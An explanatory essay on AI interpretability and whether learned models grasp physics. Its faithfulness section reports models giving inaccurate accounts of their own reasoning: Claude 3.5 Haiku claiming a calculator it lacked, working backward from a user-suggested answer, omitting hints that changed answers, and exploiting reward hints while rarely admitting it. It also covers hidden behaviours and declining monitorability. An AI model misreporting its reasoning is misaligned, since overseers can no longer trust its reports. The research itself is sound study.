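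A dictionary can still be useful without explaining any single answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training. Facts were harder to trace to particular neurons. In the first part of their study, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

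For the hospital, a dictionary might show that one of the network's neurons responds to the mark left by a particular scanner. The doctors would have good reason to worry that the network can distinguish images from that scanner, but they would not know whether the neuron had affected the output for any particular patient. To find out, someone would have to trace its signal through the later layers, or switch the neuron off and see whether the output changed.

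## Tracing one answer, and comparing it with what the model says

Following a neuron's signal through the later layers takes a great deal of work, but in March 2025 a team at Anthropic published traces of individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's large commercial language models. One trace covers the sum 36 + 59. Anyone who learned addition at school can judge the steps, and the researchers could also ask the model how it had done the sum.

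### A readable stand-in

The neurons of a transformer read from the residual stream and write back to it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to replace the neurons with units that people can interpret more easily, called features. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a great many features and only a few are active at once, but it can stand in for the neurons because it computes what they write from what they read. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

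The stand-in is not exact. For a smaller, 18-layer model, it picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back what the stand-in misses as *error nodes*. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the output on that prompt matches exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

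With the attention patterns fixed, the signal that reaches each feature is a weighted sum, like the one inside a neuron. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions for one prompt, with features as points and contributions as arrows.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows that contribute least to the output. Removing more makes the graph less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 out of 1 with 236 points, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

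The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing the state would not have had this effect if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

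### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main parallel paths, one leading to the approximate size of the answer and the other to its exact last digit.

| | Rough size | Last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features for the numbers | Add something near 57 | Add something that ends in 9 |
| Features for the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
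| Features for the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision, so "two paths" simplifies the graph a little.)

The features in the middle row work like entries in a table of sums. The network needs them because it cannot produce a feature that responds only when the sum is 5 in a single step. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its non-linear function, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined value as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which use the same four numbers. If the feature is active for the first two sums, it must therefore also be active for at least one of the others. The staircase lamp needs its two middle neurons for the same reason, since a single ReLU that is active when either switch alone is up must also be active when both are up or both are down.

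To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of chosen groups of features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the rough path without affecting the last digit. When they reversed the table entry for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the information about size remained but the last digit was lost.

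The details fit less well. The answer 98 looks like the result of adding 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The same table entry also turned up in texts that contain no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so the citation's year should be 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry has a definite function in the model and is not just a way of describing one prompt.

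Addition is an unusually easy case, however, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. Relying on ordinary text, they had earlier mistaken the entry for 6 and 9 for a feature meaning "the sum ends in 5". Researchers could not catch a similar mistake this way in a model that reads chest X-rays, because they cannot test every possible X-ray.

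Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to many other tasks in a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model.

One of the successes comes close to the doctor's question about a single patient. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and Haiku suggested asking her about visual disturbances. The graph led from her pregnancy and blood pressure to features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt had not named, and from there to its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a poor appetite, which fits the other diagnosis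 it had represented, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. In another case, Haiku sensibly suggested asking a tired and breathless man about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other.

### Carrying the one

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the graph contains no carrying, and the 9 in the tens place comes from an estimate of the whole sum.

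The answer of 98 after the first intervention is also consistent with carrying, since someone who adds that way and misreads 36 as 39 would get 98 too. The stronger evidence against carrying is that the "near 92" features hardly changed. In the school method, the tens depend on the ones, so disturbing the last digits should disturb the tens as well. Someone who believed Haiku's explanation would therefore have expected these features to change more than they did.

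The explanation can be fluent and wrong because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition from different examples. Training on correct sums favours any weights that produce the right answers, while training on people's explanations of sums favours weights that produce similar explanations, which nearly always describe carrying. The loss compares each output with the training text, but never compares the explanation with the activations that produced the sum. A model can therefore become very good at explaining arithmetic without any access to how it does arithmetic itself, and without intending to deceive. Lindsey remarks in Scientific American that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either.

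### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after answering. Many newer models write a chain of thought before answering, and this can help cause the answer because each new token depends on the text so far. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports what caused the answer, and only some are.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written in its working. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers could not rule out one that their method had missed. In the third, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine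 was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to arrive at the new one. In the square root example, the model gave the correct root whatever the user suggested.

Tracing every answer would take too long, so most tests of faithfulness use only the text. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to C when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. A model that switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions, and mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, scores 40 per cent.

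*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent on this test and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space does not explain the low scores. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the scores a little before they levelled off. In a related experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints that earned them reward, but they mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

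Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29 per cent of those given with a hint. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low scores of 2025 are not typical of all reasoning models. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Models mentioned a user's suggestion in 53.9 per cent of cases, but hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5 per cent.

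The scores also depend on how mentions of a hint are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall score varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of classifier could therefore explain a gap of five points between two models, but not a gap of 50.

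Young's keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5 per cent of the models' hidden working but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers they gave to users. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap may instead arise because the answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. A keyword search also counts working that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

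These tests cover one kind of omission. Using a hint takes almost no working, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But a model may be unable to complete a long calculation without writing out the intermediate steps, which is one reason to think that chains of thought can be useful even if they are not always faithful. Young reports an argument by Baker and colleagues that a reader may still be able to detect dangerous behaviour from text that does not fully match the computation. This weaker property is called *monitorability*, and it may not last. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

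### Asking a model about its own activations

A model that gives a false account of how it worked out a sum has not reported its method, but it may still have some access to its internal states. To test for such access, a researcher needs to know what is in the activations, and one way to be sure is to insert something known into them.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its activations. His technique is *concept injection*, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a use of activation steering. The researcher finds an activation pattern associated with a concept, such as bread, and adds it at a chosen strength while the model is doing something else. The researcher then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

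Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) covers the experiments and the work that followed them. An Italian summary, MeteoWeb's *I modelli di intelligenza artificiale avvertono quando qualcosa cambia dentro di loro* (2026), reports that the best Claude model detected and named the concept in 20 per cent of the trials with an injection, and never reported an injected thought in the trials without one. For example, after the researchers injected a pattern for capital letters, the model reported what seemed to be a planted thought connected with shouting.

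The false-alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate. If the model had also reported injected thoughts in 20 per cent of the control trials, its hits would not have been evidence that it could detect them. Its record of zero false alarms is impressive but does not prove that the true rate is zero. With 100 control trials, a true rate of 3 per cent would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The model detected only one injection in five, and even that is a best case. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination of the method in open models, this hit rate holds for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the most favourable layer and strength of injection.

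Naming the concept is also weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the pattern for "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. MeteoWeb reports that the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman therefore separated noticing an injection from naming it. When the models named the wrong concept, it tended to be unrelated to the injected one. After an injection of "denim", for example, a model might say "apple". Models could also detect an injection when they could not reliably identify the concept. These results count against the idea that the models identified the concept by introspection, and are consistent with a cruder signal that something unusual had happened.

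Such a signal can also exist inside a model without appearing in its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and then asked about them. In its ordinary answers, the model denied that anything had happened. The researchers also applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, and found clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in such models might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and a denial is poor evidence that a model has no access to its own states.

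None of these experiments tested whether a model can report the internal steps that led to its answer. A model that can detect that someone has added a pattern for bread may still be unable to report that it estimated a sum at 92 and looked up the last digit separately. Introspection may become a useful source of clues, but researchers would still have to check them against the activations.

### What a trace leaves open

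Each graph covers one prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 does not show how the model adds 47 and 25, or two six-digit numbers. For small sums, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between features across all 10,000 prompts and found the same kinds of steps. In most other areas, they found such general connections hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have sizeable connections that have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together.

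A graph may also miss the important step even for the prompt it was built from. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it chose B because a "correct answer" feature was active on B. The graph does not show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. For a garbled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what led the model to refuse.

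Even a complete graph that passes its tests may not be the only one that would. We can see this by putting both lamp networks from the first section into one:

score = ½·(h1 − 2·h2) + ½·(g1 + g2)

The lamp is on if the score is above 0.25. The first half is the counting network and the second half is the differencing network. One researcher deletes the second half, finds that all four answers are still right, and concludes that the network counts. Another deletes the first half, gets the same four answers, and concludes that it takes differences. Each has found a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, because the other half gives the same answers without it.

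In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks that compute logical functions of this sort. They found that different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one fitting interpretation. More tests can narrow the choice. For example, with both switches at 0.5, the counting half alone turns the lamp on, as the full network does, while the differencing half leaves it off. But a researcher who has found one good circuit in a large network usually does not know how many others there are, or which further test would distinguish them.

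A natural response is to look for the smallest circuit that works, but this is hard. A network of 60 neurons has 2⁶⁰ possible subsets. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 37 years, and each additional neuron would double the time. A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the task, no method can be both fast and certain to succeed on every network, under standard assumptions in computer science.

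This worst-case result means that any fast method will fail on some networks, but it doesn't show that these include the networks people actually train. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is hard in the same general sense, yet in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. Some trained networks may have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, as the rotations did in the modular addition network, but the proof doesn't show how common this is. An explanation can also use a small circuit that isn't the smallest, but then researchers can't claim that every part of it matters.

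### How much of a large model anyone has traced

The Anthropic researchers chose the prompts behind the one-in-four figure and judged the graphs themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of a model's ordinary behaviour people can explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and described an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

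Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measured part of this gap for Llama-3.1-8B. They used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features, and did not decide in advance which behaviours to look for. For each of 10 million prompts, a program selected the neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. It then searched for neurons that had been selected together unusually often, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

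The researchers tested the groups on another 10 million prompts by switching neurons off and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure of distance was

D = sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens

where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the change. D is zero if nothing changes. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the model was certain of a word and now gives it a probability of one half. A group counted as necessary if removing it gave a distance of at least 0.7. It counted as sufficient if the distance stayed at or below 0.2 when the researchers removed the other neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that are active on a large share of all prompts. They also required that removing nearly all the neurons in those layers should matter, since otherwise any group would pass the test of sufficiency.

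After "an", a group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel. Removing the six gave a typical distance of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four of the generally active neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 in those layers gave only 0.053. The six seem to be redundant, because removing any one of them does almost no damage, so someone who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

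On 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests for at least one layer. The share was 8.7 per cent for groups that accounted for at least four of the model's 32 layers, and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. Even these prompts are only partly explained, because the tests cover only the neurons in certain layers at the last position of the prompt and leave the attention steps unchanged. Many of the groups do simple jobs, such as completing a common phrase or closing a bracket. The other 89.7 per cent of prompts may depend on groups that the search missed, or on computation spread over too many neurons for any small group to account for it.

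## Right answers without the right theory

A complete trace of the X-ray network might show that it relies on a faint texture in the lower lung, but not why that texture is associated with pneumonia or whether the association holds in other hospitals. Nobody could learn either from the weights, because both depend on lungs, scanners and hospital routines.

### The model or the link

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people who want to understand the world worry too much about how the model works internally. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a board. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a version in which people move if more than 70 per cent of their neighbours belong to the other group, so someone with eight neighbours stays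 if five are from the other group but moves if six are. Wherever people start, the groups end up living apart.

It makes no difference whether someone runs Schelling's model with coins on a checkerboard or on a computer. To explain a real city with it, we need evidence that people there move because they want more neighbors like themselves. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and holds that it limits our understanding more than opacity does. An opaque network that classifies photographs of moles can therefore help people understand skin disease, because there is good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous.

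In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply to Sullivan that anyone who uses Schelling's model knows its rule, because Schelling put it there. They argue that the details of the code may not matter but the rule does, and people don't know the rule a deep network follows. They also question what Sullivan says about Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from hospital records. She writes that it can answer how it is possible to predict a range of diseases. They object that this is a question about predictive modelling, not disease. They accept that a network can give people a weaker kind of understanding, for example by establishing that two things are correlated.

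The skin cancer network that relied on surgeons' ink marks suggests that each side is partly right. Dermatologists have excellent evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, but that evidence does not apply to ink. As Räz and Beisbart's argument implies, judging whether such evidence covers a particular network requires knowing at least roughly what the network uses. But a complete description of how the network detects ink would not explain why ink goes with cancer. That requires knowing that surgeons draw around the spots that worry them.

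Buijsman and Durán raise a similar doubt about a climate example from Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger. A machine learning model reproduces the past century's warming only if its inputs include human influences, and it agrees with a simple physical model of the Earth's energy balance. Knüsel and Baumberger conclude that the machine learning model can help explain the warming. Buijsman and Durán reply that it supports the claim that human actions matter but doesn't explain why they do. They add that it is unclear whether anyone could have established the link without the physical model.

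### Where a law and a pattern disagree

Researchers can learn something about the link without examining the network's internals. They can look for conditions in which a causal law and a merely local pattern lead to different predictions, and test the network there. Ordinary test cases usually come from the same source as the training data, so a local pattern works as well on them as a law would. Similarly, observing Jupiter's moons helps in choosing between Kepler's rule and Newton's formula, while observing another planet would hardly help.

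*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to train and test a model and those it is applied to later. Experimenters who create such a shift on purpose need to know the right answers under the new conditions. They also need to make sure that the network does not fail for an irrelevant reason, such as an unfamiliar file format.

### A network that predicts planets

Planetary motion is a good test case because its law is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where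 it is.

They then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's theory, using what they call an *inductive bias probe*. A few examples never determine a rule, so any learner needs some tendency to fill the gaps in one way rather than another. To reveal this tendency, the researchers fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small set of examples of a new task, then look at its answers to other inputs.

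In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks in which the correct answer was a simple function of these quantities. A network that relied on them would give similar answers for solar systems in similar states. The transformer often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

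They also fine-tuned it to predict F, the strength of the gravitational force between two bodies. To summarise its answers, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies. This formula does not contain the distance, so a planet that moved twice as far from its star would feel the same force, whereas Newton's law reduces the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information, and the search was able to find the law. The odd formulas only summarise poor predictions, however. They are evidence that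 the transformer did not use Newton's law to answer, but they do not reveal what it used instead.

Simplifying the problem to two bodies of similar mass in each system helped only a little. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance between the bodies. This force at least weakens with distance, but between r = 1 and r = 2 it falls by a factor of 2.7 when it should fall by a factor of 4.

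Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took networks that could predict legal moves from the record of a game and fine-tuned them to output the position on the board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Training a network to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. An orbit predictor may similarly learn little about forces if it can make its predictions by continuing a curve.

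### Two replies from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, without indicating which intervals were neighbours. The modular addition network also had to discover the order of its numbers, but there were only 113 of them. Liu and colleagues found that the orbit transformer had learned only a rough map of space, and a network without accurate distances can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

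They therefore trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. When a transformer could use 100 past positions, the shape of the planet's ellipse was almost perfectly readable from its activations (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), and the force was less readable (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

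Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the star 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull adds 0.04 × (−1, 0), which brings it to (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

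The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that came closer to Newton.

This is good evidence that the training set-up determines what a transformer learns about orbits, but weaker evidence that a transformer has discovered Newton's law. Every planet in the new simulations circled the same central mass, so the networks could not learn how the force depends on mass. The fact that the force was readable is also not very surprising. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration by adding and subtracting three positions, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions already has nearly everything needed to calculate it. The researchers also knew Newton's theory, which is why they chose two positions. They expect a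 Newtonian network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they say this is speculation.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the test in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted only a weighted sum of its activations to the force. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the predicted forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. When they fine-tuned the transformer as Vafa and colleagues did, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the transformer's information about speed and distance weakened during fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure.

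Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network appear to have learned more than it has. In simulations of a supernova, the networks predicted poorly and a readout of the energy was off by 140 per cent on average. Fine-tuning cut this error to 18 per cent by teaching the network the answer, although the original network had evidently not learned the physics.

Internò and colleagues tested whether the activations contain information about the force, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer builds on that information when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that several quantities may be readable from the same activations, and that a readout does not show which one the network uses. The readout's forces were also off by about 25 per cent on average, so the transformer contained at best a rough version of the law. A physicist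 would still have reason to be cautious about applying the network to new problems.

### Proteins with their binding sites removed

Nobody knows a simple formula for protein folding, but chemists can say what some drastic changes to a protein should do. AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, predicts the shape of a protein together with a small molecule that attaches to it, such as a drug. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position in 80.5 per cent of cases, and in 93.2 per cent when it was told which pocket of the protein to use. Traditional physics-based docking software succeeds in about 60 per cent of cases when given the pocket.

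Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold3 and three similar models on altered proteins. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the protein help to hold it in its pocket. The researchers changed all the amino acids that touch it, in three ways:

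| Change to the pocket | What chemistry leads one to expect | What the models predicted for CDK2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every amino acid becomes glycine, the smallest | Little is left to hold the ATP | All four kept the ATP in much the same place |
| Every amino acid becomes phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | The pocket fills up and pushes the ATP out | Two kept it entirely in the pocket, and the others still placed it close by |
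| Every amino acid becomes one with dissimilar properties | Both the shape and the charges no longer fit | The ATP stayed in the pocket, sometimes overlapping with the protein |

The models had seen CDK2 with ATP during training, so they might have memorised it. But the results were similar for another protein, MEK1, in a complex that was not in the training data. Three of the four models placed its drug correctly in the normal protein, and they still placed it in almost exactly the same position after each change.

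Masters and colleagues then made the changes to 285 complexes and tested AlphaFold3 on them. Of its high-confidence predictions, 78 per cent were correct for the normal proteins. After the changes, it still put the small molecule in the original position in 42 to 52 per cent of cases. The models did show some sensitivity to chemistry. When the researchers modified a sugar molecule step by step so that it could no longer form its usual bonds, one model moved it out of the pocket after the first step, and AlphaFold3 moved it gradually.

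The expected answers in these tests come from chemical reasoning, not from measurements of the altered proteins. A model of this kind also has to place the small molecule somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind. But milder mutations provide similar evidence. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3 tends to give a mutated protein the shape of the original. For mutations that strongly deform the protein, AlphaFold3 did worse than a baseline taken from the small differences between repeated structures of the same protein.

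A correct prediction can also leave out the cause. AlphaFold2 correctly predicts the shape of a single chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In nature the chain would not have this shape without haem, the iron-containing group at its centre, but AlphaFold2's input does not include haem. Buijsman and Durán quote this example from the biologists Anastassis Perrakis and Titia Sixma.

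### Evidence for something like an energy function

In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold2 has learned more than a catalogue of shapes. A protein generally folds into a shape with low energy. A program that could calculate the energy of any shape could therefore recognise the right one, though finding it among all the possible shapes might take impossibly long.

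AlphaFold2 normally uses evolutionary evidence to guide this search. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. AlphaFold2 can therefore estimate which parts are in contact by comparing related proteins from many species. Without the related proteins, its predictions for the 133 proteins in the study were poor, averaging 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

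Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld the related proteins and gave AlphaFold2 a candidate shape, which might be nearly right or badly wrong. They did this for thousands of candidates per protein and ranked them using AlphaFold2's confidence and how far it changed each shape. The rankings closely matched the candidates' true quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a well-known program whose energy function scientists designed by hand. AlphaFold2 could therefore identify good shapes that it could not find by itself, as one would expect if it had learned something like an energy function and used evolutionary data to guide the search.

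This is hard to reconcile with the view that AlphaFold2 only looks up similar proteins. But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean a score that is best near the natural shape, not literal thermodynamic energy. AlphaFold2 could have learned such a score from what natural proteins look like, and natural proteins do not have pockets stuffed with phenylalanine. The studies also tested different versions of AlphaFold on different tasks. Together, they suggest that these models have learned regularities that hold widely among natural proteins but do not reliably extend to proteins that evolution would not have produced.

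### Weather with and without equations

Physical and learned weather models can be compared directly because they forecast the same days. A physical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the day it is forecasting. A learned model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, using weights fitted to about four decades of past weather. Its training data also depend on theory, because meteorologists use a physical model to fill the gaps between past observations.

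Learned weather models are now very accurate. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one, AIFS, alongside its physical model in February 2025, and reported that it was up to 20 per cent better on many measures. In December 2025 the United States weather service introduced a learned model that uses about 0.3 per cent of the computing power of its physical one. The agency reported that the learned model predicted the paths of tropical storms better but their strength worse.

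Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested whether such a model responds to disturbances as the atmosphere would, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024). They used Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, and started it from average conditions that never occur on any actual day. One of their tests concerns the balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator and the ground, the wind speed v is roughly

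v = (pressure difference ÷ distance) / (ρ·f)

where ρ is the density of the air and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. With ρ = 1.2 kg/m³ and f = 0.0001 per second, a difference of 1 hectopascal (100 pascals) over 100 km goes with a wind of about 8 metres per second. Hakim and Masanam disturbed the pressure pattern in an atmosphere at rest, without adding the matching wind. Within about six hours of forecast time, the model had produced winds in balance with the pressure.

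It also passed their other tests. A steady source of heat in the tropics set off the waves that theory predicts, and a small disturbance in the jet stream grew into a realistic storm with fronts. A patch of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic developed into a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not if they removed all the moisture from the air. Hurricanes get their energy from moisture, and the training data contain no days with completely dry air. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics. Their evidence is strong for disturbances of this kind, because a model that only matched whole weather maps from the past would have found no suitable match.

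In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several copies of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, including one on all the weather between 1979 and 2015 and one on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. The two were about equally accurate for the world's weather in general, but the second could not forecast category 5 storms and predicted much weaker ones. An accuracy score averaged over the globe did not reveal this failure.

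The researchers also removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin. A copy trained on strong cyclones in the Pacific but not in the Atlantic still had some skill in forecasting the strongest Atlantic storms. The model could apply some of what it learned about strong cyclones in one basin to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Physical models also tend to underestimate the strongest storms when their grid boxes are too large, but their equations don't depend on whether such a storm has happened before.

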